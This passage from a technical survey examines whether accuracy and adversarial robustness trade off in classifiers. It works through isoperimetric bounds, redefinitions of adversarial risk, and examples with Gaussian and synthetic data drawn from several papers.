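All of these calculations use the usual definition of adversarial risk, which keeps the true label fixed when the input is perturbed. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* argues that this creates an illusion of a tradeoff. To classify two nearby inputs from different classes correctly, a classifier must change its prediction between them, and the usual definition counts that change as an error.

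The paper's alternative definition relies on a base classifier g, such as human vision. A shift counts as adversarial only if f agreed with g before the shift, g gives the same label after it, and f does not. The redefined adversarial risk is the probability that such a shift exists within the budget:

P(f(X) = g(X), and some ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε has g(X + Δ) = g(X) but f(X + Δ) ≠ g(X)).

Mistakes on unmodified inputs do not count here, because the standard risk already includes them.

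If g is a Bayes classifier, choosing f = g minimises the standard risk. It also makes the redefined risk zero, because that risk counts only shifts that leave g's label unchanged. Any classifier that minimises the standard risk plus a multiple of the redefined risk must therefore be a Bayes classifier, whatever the multiple. The paper proves this for the 0/1 loss and for the logistic loss, a smooth loss common in training, provided the label probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 50%.

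In the example with unequal classes and ε = 0.1, the new definition reverses the ranking of the two classifiers. The classifier with cuts at 1 and 2 now has an adversarial risk of 0%. The one with cuts at 1.1 and 1.9 has a risk of 2%, because the adversary can, for example, move a B input from 1.15 to 1.05, where the true label is still B but the classifier predicts A.

#### The margin condition

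The paper also gives a margin condition under which the usual definition produces no tradeoff. The condition requires a Bayes classifier with zero boundary mass, meaning that its label almost never changes within distance ε of an input. This classifier has the lowest standard risk and no boundary error, so for any λ ≥ 0, every minimiser of R + λ(R_ε − R) is a Bayes classifier. Labels can be noisy as long as inputs with different most likely labels are far enough apart.

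A companion theorem shows that the margin condition is also necessary. If no Bayes classifier satisfies it, then for every sufficiently large λ, the minimisers of the same objective are not Bayes classifiers. But this does not establish a tradeoff between the two risks, because when λ > 1, raising the standard risk at a fixed adversarial risk lowers the objective. The equal classes in the example above and the two equal Gaussian classes from the first section both violate the condition, yet in each case a single classifier minimises both risks.

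The same distinction affects the paper's test on synthetic data. The inputs are uniform on two squares with sides of length 2, separated by a gap of 2. Each square has a different more likely label, with probability 70%, so the Bayes risk is 30%. A vertical cut halfway between the squares satisfies the margin condition for ℓ∞ budgets up to 1. Linear classifiers fitted to 100,000 examples had a standard risk that stayed at 30% for budgets up to 1. For larger budgets, the standard risk rose above 30% when λ was large, but with a small λ the fitted classifier remained a Bayes classifier.

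Direct calculation shows that this rise does not always reflect a tradeoff. At ε = 1.2, the middle cut has a boundary mass of 10% and an adversarial risk of 10% + 90% × 30% = 37%. Pairing inputs from the two classes shows that no classifier has a lower adversarial risk, so the middle cut still minimises both risks. A constant classifier has standard and adversarial risks of 50%, yet it does better on the weighted objective once λ exceeds about 2.9. A tradeoff begins only at ε ≈ 1.57, where the constant classifier becomes more robust than the middle cut. The margin condition is therefore sufficient to rule out a tradeoff, but not necessary.

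The paper cites user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10, a dataset of real images, violates the margin condition for ℓ∞ budgets larger than 0.1, which is more than researchers typically use. It leaves open whether the dataset also violates the condition at typical budgets.

#### The joint-risk experiment

If the margin condition holds, ordinary training and adversarial training should approach the same classifier as network capacity increases. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using small budgets so that the condition would hold at least approximately. As capacity increased, the joint risk (standard plus adversarial) of ordinarily trained networks fell, and so did the standard risk of networks trained adversarially with λ = 1.

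Both trends fit the theory, but they are weak evidence against a tradeoff. A more flexible network can reduce both risks while they are far above their lowest possible values, even if no classifier can reach both minima at once. The experiment does not estimate those minima. The paper also acknowledges that its theory concerns risks over the whole distribution, while training minimises error on a finite sample.

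#### What the new definition gives up

The redefined risk depends on a base classifier g whose labels are rarely available in practice, because people can label a set of photographs but not every possible shift of each one. If g is not a Bayes classifier, a tradeoff returns, as the paper acknowledges, because minimising the standard risk moves f towards a Bayes classifier while minimising the redefined risk moves it towards g.

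Some attacks that can do harm do not count as errors under the new definition. If someone alters a handwritten 1 on a cheque until it looks like a 7, a system that reads it as a 7 makes no adversarial error under this definition, but the bank pays the wrong amount. The fixed label is the right standard here because the alteration did not change the amount the writer intended. If the task is instead to describe what the image now shows, 7 is correct and the redefined risk is more appropriate.

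Even where the new definition removes the tradeoff, high accuracy does not guarantee robustness. The paper considers two Gaussian classes with means w and −w, where most coordinates of w are zero and so carry no information about the label. A linear classifier can weight the useful coordinates correctly and still give each useless one a tiny weight. These weights barely affect the clean error, but their effects can add up when an adversary shifts all the useless coordinates slightly.

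For instance, suppose that w has length 3, the noise in each coordinate has unit variance, and there are 10,000 useless coordinates with weights of ±0.01. The clean error is about 0.22%, compared with a Bayes risk of 0.13%. Shifting each useless coordinate by 0.18 can change the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.18 = 18, while the score averages 9 for one class and −9 for the other. The adversary can therefore reverse more than 99% of the predictions. The Bayes classifier's labels do not change, because it ignores these coordinates.

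If the useless coordinates are always zero in the data, the weights on them do not affect standard risk, and the classifier is a Bayes classifier. There are then several Bayes classifiers with the same standard risk but very different adversarial risks. The paper proves that gradient descent from random initial weights is likely to reach one with a redefined adversarial risk of at least 95%.

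## Bounds from the concentration of the data distribution

The examples so far calculate the boundary mass separately for each classifier. Isoperimetric inequalities can give a lower bound on it for all classifiers at once, because they limit how small the boundary of a set of a given size can be. In the plane, for instance, a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. For a decision region, size means probability, and the boundary is the part of the region outside its ε-core. On some data distributions, every region of moderate size has a large boundary, so no classifier can divide the data among several labels without a large boundary mass.

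### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Let z be a list of d independent random numbers, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Φ(a) be the probability that one such number is below a. For any set A of such lists, let A_t contain every point within Euclidean distance t of A. In the 1970s Borell, and independently Sudakov and Tsirelson, proved that

if P(z ∈ A) = Φ(a), then P(z ∈ A_t) ≥ Φ(a + t).

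Equality holds for a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. Adding a layer of thickness t to any other set of the same probability increases its probability by at least as much. For example, if a set has probability 50%, at least 84.1% of the distribution lies within distance 1 of it and at least 97.7% lies within distance 2.

The inequality does not depend on the number of dimensions d, although the typical length of z is about √d. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical point is about 100 from the origin, yet at least 97.7% of points lie within distance 2 of any set that has probability 50%. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

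### A limit for data from a smooth generator

Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but a neural network can turn Gaussian noise into realistic images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that the data come from such a generator g, which maps a random "latent" vector z to an image g(z). They also assume that the generator is smooth, in the sense that nearby latent vectors give nearby images:

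‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂),

where ω is an increasing function. If ω(t) = Lt, a latent step of length 1 changes the image by at most L.

Their Theorem 1 follows from the isoperimetric inequality in four steps. Let p_i be the probability that the classifier gives label i, and assume that the classifier has no ties.

1. Sort the latent vectors by the label that the classifier gives to their images. The vectors with a label other than i have total probability 1 − p_i. Choose a_i so that Φ(a_i) = 1 − p_i.
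2. Extend this set by a distance t. Its probability is now at least Φ(a_i + t), so the vectors with label i that lie within t of a different label have probability at least Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i).
3. Add up these probabilities. No vector counts twice, because each has only one label.
4. Return to the images. A latent step of length t moves the image by at most ω(t), so an adversary with budget ε = ω(t) can change the prediction for all of these images.

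The result is

D_ε(f) ≥ Σ_i [Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i)], with ε = ω(t).

For k equally common predictions, every p_i is 1/k, and the formula gives these lower bounds on the boundary mass:

| Number of equal regions | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3% | 68.3% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 77.1% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 76.5% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler formula, 1 − √(π/2)·e^(−t²/2), which holds whenever no region has more than half the probability. It is much weaker at short distances. At t = 1 it gives 24%, compared with 68.3% from the full formula for two equal regions.

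The adversary in this proof uses only images that the generator can produce. The same lower bound applies to an adversary who may use any image, since that adversary is at least as strong. Fawzi and colleagues show that one can modify any classifier so that this extra freedom at most halves the distance to the nearest successful attack. The modified classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can produce, which leaves its predictions on generated images unchanged.

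### Why more classes mean more boundary

A small region has a larger share of its probability near its edge than a large region does. In the table's middle column, a region with probability 50% has at least 68.3% of its inputs within distance 1 of another region, and a region with probability 1% has at least 95.6%. Splitting a region between two labels also keeps the old boundary and adds a new one between the two parts.

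Fawzi and colleagues also give an upper bound on the average latent distance to another label, which decreases slowly as the number of labels grows. For equal regions, the average distance is at most 0.80 with two labels, 0.47 with ten and 0.28 with a thousand.

Two regions can attain the lower bound exactly. If a hyperplane separates them, each region and its complement are half-spaces, so step 2 holds with equality. Three regions cannot attain the bound, because all three would have to be half-spaces. Two disjoint half-spaces have parallel boundaries, so the third region would be the slab between them.

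For three equal regions at t = 1, the bound is 77.1%. Two parallel cuts give a boundary mass of 84.7%. Three flat cuts that meet at 120° angles, like the arms of a Y, give a smaller mass of 81.2%.

Milman and Neeman (2018), in *The Gaussian Multi-Bubble Conjecture*, proved that the Y shape is the best possible arrangement at very short distances. They measure the total Gaussian perimeter, the size of the boundary weighted by the density of the data. For small t, the boundary mass is about 2t times this perimeter. They show that, for up to d + 1 regions with fixed probabilities, the perimeter is smallest when we choose equidistant points, one per region, and assign each input to its nearest point. Any other arrangement has a larger perimeter, unless it differs from this one only on a set of probability zero.

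At t = 0.01, the Y shape has a boundary mass of about 1.20%, compared with 1.45% for parallel cuts and a lower bound of 1.09% from Theorem 1. The multi-bubble theorem therefore raises the lower bound for three equal classes by about a tenth, but it does not establish that the Y shape is best at t = 1. With 100 latent dimensions, the theorem covers up to 101 classes, which is enough for CIFAR-10 but not for a task with a thousand labels. According to the survey *Multi-Bubble Isoperimetric Problems* (2025), the Gaussian problem is fully solved for this range, but the methods do not yet handle some cases in ordinary space, such as four bubbles in three dimensions.

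### From boundary mass to the two risks

The formula correctly gives zero for a constant classifier, but such a classifier makes many clean errors. Let π_i be the fraction of examples whose true label is i. If the classifier gives label i more often than it occurs, at least p_i − π_i of the data must receive that label wrongly. Adding this up over the labels that the classifier gives too often yields

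R(f) ≥ ½ Σ_i |p_i − π_i|.

The right-hand side is half the sum of the absolute differences between the region probabilities and the class frequencies. A classifier can therefore reduce its boundary mass below the limit for the true class frequencies only by predicting some classes more often than they occur, which causes clean errors.

We can combine this with the inequality R + R_ε ≥ R + max{R, D_ε} from the previous section. Suppose two classes are equally common and the budget corresponds to a latent distance of 1. A classifier with equal regions has a boundary mass of at least 68.3%, so its risks sum to at least 68.3%. If it gives one label 80% of the time, its clean error is at least 30% and its boundary mass at least 53.0%, so the sum is at least 83.0%. If it always gives the same label, the sum is 100%. The lower bound is smallest when the regions are equal, so the sum is at least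 68.3% for every classifier. With ten equally common classes, the same calculation gives a minimum of 88.7%.

If the input determines the label, these limits can also imply a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. A classifier with no clean errors must predict each label as often as it occurs, so its adversarial risk is at least the isoperimetric bound for the true class frequencies. A constant classifier has an adversarial risk of 1 − 1/k with k equally likely classes. The bound reaches this value at a latent distance of 0.67 for two classes and 1.04 for ten, and beyond that distance the constant classifier is more robust than any perfectly accurate one.

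A tradeoff can also exist at shorter distances, though this argument does not prove one there. Suppose the input is Gaussian and the true label is the sign of its first coordinate. A classifier that cuts this coordinate at zero makes no clean errors, and its adversarial risk at ε = 1 is 68.3%, exactly the isoperimetric minimum for two regions of equal probability. Moving the cut to 1, where the data are less dense, raises the clean error to 34.1% and lowers the adversarial risk to 47.7%. Pairing nearby examples from the two classes shows that no classifier has an adversarial risk lower than this.

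At ε = 0.1 there is still a tradeoff, but it hardly matters. The cut at zero has an adversarial risk of 7.97%. The lowest possible value is 7.93%, and the cut that attains it, at 0.1, has a clean error of 4.0%. Moving the cut from zero to 0.1 would lower accuracy by four percentage points and adversarial risk by only 0.04 points.

### Bahmani's Theorem 1

The Gaussian bound depends on one particular distribution. Bahmani replaces it with a constant C that compares how much predictions vary over the whole distribution with how much they vary within the budget. For the 0/1 loss, let X and X′ now be two independent inputs, and let C be the smallest number for which

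½P(f(X) ≠ f(X′)) ≤ C·D_ε(f)

holds for every classifier f. This makes C an isoperimetric ratio. It is large if some classifier can cut the data into sizeable regions with little boundary mass, and small if every such division has a lot of boundary. For Gaussian inputs and two labels, the flat cut through the middle gives the largest ratio, so C is 0.25/0.683 ≈ 0.37 at ε = 1 and about 3.1 at ε = 0.1.

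Let V = ½P(Y ≠ Y′) be half the probability that two independent examples have different true labels. V is positive even if the input determines the label, unlike the label disagreement in Proposition 2. V is 25% for two equally likely classes and 45% for ten.

The first of the four-label inequalities behind Lemma 1, averaged over pairs of independent examples, gives V ≤ R + ½P(f(X) ≠ f(X′)), and the definition of C gives V ≤ R + C·D_ε. Proposition 2 limits D_ε to at most R + R_ε, so

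(C + 1)R + C·R_ε ≥ V.

Bahmani's proof supports this left-hand side, but the printed inequality (16) has (C + 1)R + R_ε, which omits the factor C on the adversarial risk. The second version of the preprint has the same error.

The printed form is false in general. In the three-interval example from the previous section, with unequal classes, the accurate classifier has R = 0 and R_ε = 11%. The printed left-hand side is therefore 11% for every C, while V is 27%. The form with C·R_ε holds because C is at least 11 on this distribution, since a single cut at 1.5 divides the data 65% to 35% with a boundary mass of 2%, which gives a ratio of (0.65 × 0.35)/0.02 ≈ 11.4.

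When C is at most 1, the printed inequality is correct, because C·R_ε is then no larger than R_ε. For larger C, the theorem still limits the two risks after a change of constants. Since R_ε ≥ D_ε, one can even drop a term and write

R + C·R_ε ≥ V, and therefore R + R_ε ≥ V / max{1, C}.

For two equal classes with Gaussian inputs, a classifier without clean errors must have R_ε ≥ V/C, which is 68.3% at ε = 1, the same value as the isoperimetric bound. In the three-interval example, however, the lower bound on the sum is at most 2.4%, weaker than the 4% from pairing nearby examples. The constant C depends on the easiest way to cut the inputs, even if that cut has little to do with the labels.

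The theorem gives a necessary condition for accurate and robust classification. Both risks can be small compared with V only if C is large, which means that some classifier can divide the distribution into regions with little probability mass near their boundaries. This condition is not sufficient, because those regions may not match the classes.

### Distributions that escape the limit

If two classes form clusters more than 2ε apart, a classifier can separate them with no boundary mass. C is then infinite, and Bahmani's bound is trivial. The bound of Fawzi and colleagues also becomes trivial. Suppose a generator sends half of the latent vectors to one cluster and half to another at distance 4. Two almost identical latent vectors on opposite sides of the division give images at least 4 apart, so ω(t) is at least 4 even for tiny t, and the theorem gives no useful bound for perturbation budgets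 below 4.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that real data may escape in this way. They call a distribution "concentrated" when most of its mass lies in a set of very small volume. This kind of concentration can help robustness, unlike the concentration of measure behind the Gaussian bound, which limits it.

Their first theorem shows that a robust classifier requires at least one class to be concentrated. Suppose that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, far enough from its surface that no perturbation leaves the ball, and that the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of ε. If the classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ, at least one class must have a fraction 1 − δ of its examples in the ε-core of its decision region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of a set to the volume of the set with a layer added,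 limits the core's volume to

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nε)

times the volume of the region. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the core has less than one part in ten trillion of the region's volume.

Two classes might occupy the same small set, so small volume alone does not make them separable. Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of its examples, and at most a fraction γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under this condition, some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ, for any number of classes. This classifier assigns label k to S_k and everything within ε of it, after overlaps are removed. If δ = γ = 0, the condition requires examples from different classes to be more than 2ε apart.

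Pal and colleagues give an example of a distribution that avoids an earlier impossibility theorem for data on a sphere. Under that theorem, attacks succeed with high probability if the density of the smaller class has a moderate maximum. In the example, the two classes are equally common. Class 1 lies within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed pole, and its density rises without limit towards the pole so that every angle from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The theorem gives no useful lower bound here because the density of class 1 has no maximum, and Pal and colleagues show that a classifier that separates the classes with a flat cut at an angle of 0.1 is robust.

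Moving this cut slightly makes the classifier far more robust. Suppose the sphere lies in 100 dimensions and the adversary can shift inputs by an angle of up to 0.05. The cut at 0.1 makes no clean errors, but the adversary can push half of class 1 across it, so the adversarial risk is about 25%. A cut just beyond 0.15 protects all of class 1 and misclassifies only inputs of class 2 near the pole, so its standard and adversarial risks are both below 10⁻⁶⁰. This distribution strictly has a tradeoff, because only the first classifier has zero clean error, but in practice the second is almost perfect on both risks.

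The earlier theorems remain informative for distributions that are sufficiently spread out, and Pal and colleagues do not claim to refute them. They prove that robust classifiers exist, but not that a training method can find one from a limited number of examples. Their first theorem derives concentration from the existence of a robust classifier, so they rely on human vision and existing networks with guaranteed robustness to suggest that natural images are concentrated.

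### What the limits imply for images

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) avoid assumptions about a generator by counting every possible digital image equally. An image has n × n pixels with h colour values each, and every value is scaled to between 0 and 1. If a class contains at most half of all possible images, then for every c > 0, a fraction smaller than 2e^(−2c²) of its images keep their label under every change to at most 2 + c·n·√h colour values.

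For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, this means that an adversary can move 99% of the images in such a class out of it by changing at most 92 of the 3,072 values in each image. At 224 × 224 pixels, changing 633 of 150,528 values is enough. The proof treats images as points in a network, with links between images that differ in one value. An isoperimetric theorem for this network takes the place of the Gaussian inequality.

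No limit that covers all classifiers can be much stronger. Dai and Gifford describe a classifier that adds up all the colour values and checks whether the total is above half its maximum. Its robustness grows in proportion to n, as the upper limit does. The 2023 conference version of their paper, *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, has the same growth rates.

The same limit applies to human vision. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels images on a screen and leaves random static unlabelled. The labelled images then make up less than half of all possible images, so a small change can turn most of them into images the person would not label. Line drawings are consistent with this, since a few strokes covering a tiny fraction of the pixels can add a recognisable object to a picture.

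The theorem does not show that photographs are vulnerable. Almost all possible images look like static, and photographs are such a small share of them that every photograph in a class could belong to the robust 1%. The perturbations are also large by the standards of the field: for 8-bit images of CIFAR-10 size, the ℓ2 version of the theorem needs a budget of about 3.7 to reach 99% of a class, about 26 times the 36/255 mentioned in the first section.

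Fawzi and colleagues come closer to real photographs by training their generator on CIFAR-10. It has 100 latent dimensions, and they estimated its smoothness from samples. With that estimate, their theorem implies that for any classifier with ten equal regions, perturbations no longer than 10% of the average image length can change the predictions for at least a quarter of the generated images. A CIFAR-10 image with every value equal to ½ has an ℓ2 length of 27.7, so 10% is about 2.8, or about twenty times the budget of 36/255. If the generator's changes were proportional to the latent distance, the guaranteed boundary mass at that smaller budget would be only about 1.4%.

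Trained networks failed at distances much shorter than this bound. For the most robust network in the experiment, the corresponding perturbation was 0.2% of the average image length, a fiftieth of the bound. Fawzi and colleagues think better classifiers could close part of the gap, but they also think the bound is loose because it assumes the generator's greatest sensitivity everywhere. On photographs of house numbers, they also compared the bound with measurements in latent space, where it doesn't depend on the generator's smoothness. The bound there was only about two and a half times the measured distance.

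The limit for generated images applies to real photographs only if the two distributions are close. Fawzi and colleagues measure this difference by δ, the average distance one would have to move the generated images to reproduce the real distribution. Their bound on the average perturbation needed to change a prediction grows by δ, so it cannot guarantee successful attacks at budgets smaller than δ.

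A smooth generator also produces intermediate images, such as blends of a cat and a dog, as it moves from one class to another. If such blends are rare among real photographs, the generator may be filling in gaps between the classes. Fawzi and colleagues accept this possibility and conclude that if human vision is robust to all small perturbations, then a smooth generator with many latent dimensions cannot describe natural images. Measuring distances between photographs of different classes tests more directly whether such gaps exist.

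## Data distributions for which the best classifiers are known

For some artificial distributions, we can write down both the Bayes classifier and the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk, and compare them directly. Neither is known for photographs. The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in these artificial distributions ranges from severe to nonexistent, depending on how the information about the label is spread over the input.

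### An accurate signal that the adversary can reverse

The distribution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* has two equally common labels, +1 and −1. The first coordinate of the input equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηY, where Y is the label and η is small. Each of these d coordinates is only weakly correlated with the label, but their average has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With η = 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. If p = 0.95, the first coordinate matches it only 95% of the time.

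An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η can shift every weak coordinate by 2η against the label, which moves its mean from ηY to −ηY. The weak coordinates then have the same distribution as those of the other class. With d = 10,000, the shift is 0.06 per coordinate, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Reversing the first coordinate would take a shift of at least 1.

The paper proves that a classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). In terms of the two risks, every classifier satisfies

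1 − R_ε(f) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) R(f).

The case p = 0.95 shows why. When the first coordinate is +1 and the weak coordinates look negative, the unattacked inputs are negative examples with a misleading first coordinate, which make up 2.5% of the data. The attacked inputs are positive examples with a correct first coordinate, which make up 47.5%. No classifier can tell the two groups apart. A classifier that labels some fraction of these inputs +1 gets that fraction of the attacked examples right and the same fraction of the clean ones wrong, so it gains 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. On inputs where the first coordinate and the weak ones agree, the attacked examples are the rare group, and a classifier gains only one point of robust accuracy for every 19 points of clean accuracy it loses. Overall, then, no classifier can gain more than 19 points of robust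 accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost.

As a bound on the sum of the risks, this becomes

R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ 1 − ((2p − 1)/(1 − p)) R(f),

which is 1 − 18R(f) for p = 0.95. A classifier with a clean error of 1% has an adversarial risk of at least 81%, so its risks add up to at least 82%. At a clean error of 5%, the lower bound on the sum is only 10%, and the classifier that reads nothing but the first coordinate attains it, with 5% of each. No classifier has a lower adversarial risk than this one, because R_ε ≥ R and the theorem together imply R_ε ≥ 1 − p.

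The Bayes classifier has a clean error of at most 0.13%, and therefore an adversarial risk above 97%. This tradeoff holds for every possible classifier, and more data cannot remove it. It also fits Bahmani's interpretation, since R_ε ≤ R + D_ε means that every classifier with a clean error of 1% or less has a boundary mass of at least 80%, while a less accurate classifier avoids such a large boundary mass here.

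The theorem shows that randomly mixing the two extreme classifiers is close to optimal. For example, a classifier that uses the first coordinate for a random 20% of inputs and the average of the weak coordinates for the rest has a clean error of 1.1% and an adversarial risk of 80.9%. No classifier with that clean error can have an adversarial risk below 78.9%.

The paper considers ordinary training of a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, assuming unlimited data, p ≤ 0.975 and a slightly larger η. The resulting classifier has a standard accuracy above 99% but an adversarial accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that ignores the weak coordinates and has an accuracy of p on both measures.

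### Restricting the family of classifiers

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, offers a rival explanation, in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but isn't in the family of classifiers being used. In his main example, each of n coordinates independently equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 51% and its negative otherwise. With n = 40,000, taking the sign of the coordinates' sum gives a clean error of about 0.003%. But the sum is typically only about 800 from zero, and an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ½ can change it by 20,000.

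Using fewer coordinates makes a linear classifier harder to attack but less accurate. A classifier that reads one coordinate has standard and adversarial risks of 49%, because a shift of ½ cannot change the sign. Adding up three coordinates lowers the clean error to 48.5% but raises the adversarial risk to 86.7%, since a total shift of 1.5 reverses any majority that isn't unanimous. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier whose weights are all 0 or 1 satisfies

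R_ε(f) + R(f)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the budget but not on n. His method of proof gives γ ≈ 0.16 at ε = ½, so a clean error of 1% implies an adversarial risk of at least 52%. (The theorem covers budgets from 0.01 upward, but the lower limit should be 0.02, the average of each coordinate times the label.) For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, he proves only that the adversarial risk stays above some fixed positive level.

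The inequality does not apply to a classifier that rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes any shift smaller than 1, so the standard and adversarial risks are both about 0.003%. This classifier minimises both, and the distribution has no tradeoff in the sense used here.

A result proved for a restricted family of classifiers shows only that no classifier in that family has both low standard risk and low adversarial risk. An engineer who can only use linear classifiers still has to trade one against the other, but a richer family might remove the tradeoff. The theorem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* covers every classifier, so a richer family cannot avoid the tradeoff it establishes.

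Rounding is easy for a neural network, so this example alone is a weak explanation for why trained networks lose accuracy. Nakkiran's other construction resembles Prach and Lampert's example in the first section. It has a tiny coordinate that reveals the label and many large ones that determine it through a rule, but the rule is hard to compute rather than hard to learn from limited data. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but any classifier that runs in less than exponential time has an adversarial risk close to 50%. Nakkiran concedes that rules this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a rule too hard for networks of a given size to compute would have the same effect.

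### Two Gaussian classes

For two Gaussian classes with the same noise in every direction, Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier, there is a linear one whose standard and adversarial risks under an ℓ2 adversary are no higher. Its boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to the line between the two means. The proof combines the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality with a classical result on the best test between two distributions. One can therefore find every optimal tradeoff between the two risks by moving a single hyperplane along that line.

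The worst attack pushes each example straight towards the cut, so the adversarial risk of a cut equals the standard risk it would have if both means were ε closer to it. The example in the first section had no tradeoff because its classes were equally common, which keeps the best cut at the midpoint. When one class is rarer, the best cut for clean data lies nearer that class, and the attack moves the best cut further towards it. Dobriban and colleagues describe this as an amplified class imbalance.

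Even a mild class imbalance can raise the clean error of the most robust classifier. Suppose the means are +1 and −1 and ε = 0.75. With equal classes, the threshold with the lowest adversarial risk has a clean error of 15.9%. If the class at +1 makes up only 40% of the data, the Bayes risk falls slightly, to 15.4%, but the clean error of the most robust threshold rises to 19.1%. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) derive the exact condition under which equal class sizes give the highest Bayes risk but a local minimum in the clean error of the most robust classifier.

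### Three Gaussian classes

Now let the input be a single number, with three classes of unit variance and means −m, 0 and m. The middle class has probability π₀ and each outer class π₁. By symmetry, consider a classifier with cuts at −c and c, where c > ε. An example from the class at m withstands every attack only if it lies beyond c + ε, and one from the middle class only if it lies between −(c − ε) and c − ε. The adversarial risk is therefore

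R_ε(c) = 2π₁Φ(c + ε − m) + 2π₀Φ(ε − c).

At the minimum, moving the cut slightly must bring equal gains and losses, so the derivative is zero:

π₁ exp(−(c + ε − m)²/2) = π₀ exp(−(c − ε)²/2).

Taking logarithms and factoring the difference of the two squares gives

ln(π₀/π₁) = ½(m − 2ε)(2c − m),

c = m/2 + ln(π₀/π₁)/(m − 2ε).

Setting ε = 0 gives the cut of the Bayes classifier. The budget ε affects only the second term. This term is zero when the classes are equally common, and otherwise grows without limit as ε approaches m/2.

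For m = 4, ε = 1, π₀ = 0.8 and π₁ = 0.1, the cut moves from 2.52 to 3.04:

| | Cuts at ±2.52 (Bayes classifier) | Cuts at ±3.04 |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard risk** | **2.3%** | **3.6%** |
| Clean error in the middle class | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Clean error in the outer classes | 6.9% | 16.8% |
| **Adversarial risk** | **16.6%** | **13.6%** |
| Adversarial error in the middle class | 12.9% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial error in the outer classes | 31.6% | 51.6% |
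| Sum of the two risks | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| Lower bound on the sum from boundary mass | 16.4% | 13.1% |

The more robust classifier has 1.2 percentage points lower clean accuracy and 3.0 points lower adversarial risk, but only the common class benefits. It misclassifies examples from the two rare classes more often, with or without an attack, which an average over all examples does not show.

Dobriban and colleagues prove that these cuts are the best among classifiers that either never predict the middle class or keep the two outer regions more than 2ε apart. They conjecture the same for all classifiers. Their proof doesn't extend that far because it compares adversarial errors class by class, and they found a classifier with four intervals that no pair of cuts can match in all three classes at once. Its overall adversarial risk is still much worse, at 71.1% compared with 49.5% for the best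 pair of cuts. The tradeoff doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the Bayes classifier is essentially unique and a single less accurate classifier with a lower adversarial risk is therefore enough to establish the tradeoff.

#### Equal class sizes

If all three classes are equally common, the formula gives c = m/2 at every budget. The risks for m = 4 are as follows:

| Budget ε | Adversarial risk, cuts at ±2 | Sum of the two risks, cuts at ±2 | Adversarial risk, one cut at 0 |
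|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 11.9% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| 1.5 | 41.1% | 44.2% | 33.7% |

At ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, the cuts at ±2 minimise both risks. One can verify the conjecture directly for these budgets, because the adversary can shift the three classes towards each other so that even the Bayes classifier for the shifted data has an error of 8.9% at ε = 0.5 and 21.2% at ε = 1. The sum of the two risks quadruples between ε = 0 and ε = 1, although there is no tradeoff between them.

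With equal class sizes, a tradeoff appears only when ε exceeds about 1.33. Above this value, a single cut at zero, which never predicts the middle class, has a lower adversarial risk than the cuts at ±2, but its clean error is 33.3% rather than 3.0%. Dobriban and colleagues point out that the best cuts jump at such a point, because an attack can push every point out of a middle region narrower than 2ε, so the region only makes the outer classes easier to attack.

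Much of this loss is avoidable, as in the earlier example with three classes on a line. At ε = 1.5, a classifier that predicts the middle class only between −0.5 and 0.5 has an adversarial risk of about 35%, slightly above the minimum, and a clean error of 20.6%.

### Equal classes with unequal coordinates

Two equally common Gaussian classes can still have a tradeoff if the adversary uses a different norm. For ℓ∞ attacks and independent noise in each coordinate, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that one classifier minimises both standard and adversarial risk only if all the nonzero coordinates of the class mean have the same absolute value and the attack budget is no larger than that value. They consider this condition too symmetrical to hold in practice.

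The resulting loss of clean accuracy is often tiny. If the means are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), with unit noise and ε = 0.5, the Bayes classifier weights the coordinates in the ratio 2 to 1 and the most robust classifier in the ratio 3 to 1. Switching from the Bayes classifier to the most robust one raises the clean error from 1.27% to 1.34% and lowers the adversarial risk from 5.9% to 5.7%. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that for small ε and equal classes, the loss is at most proportional to ε².

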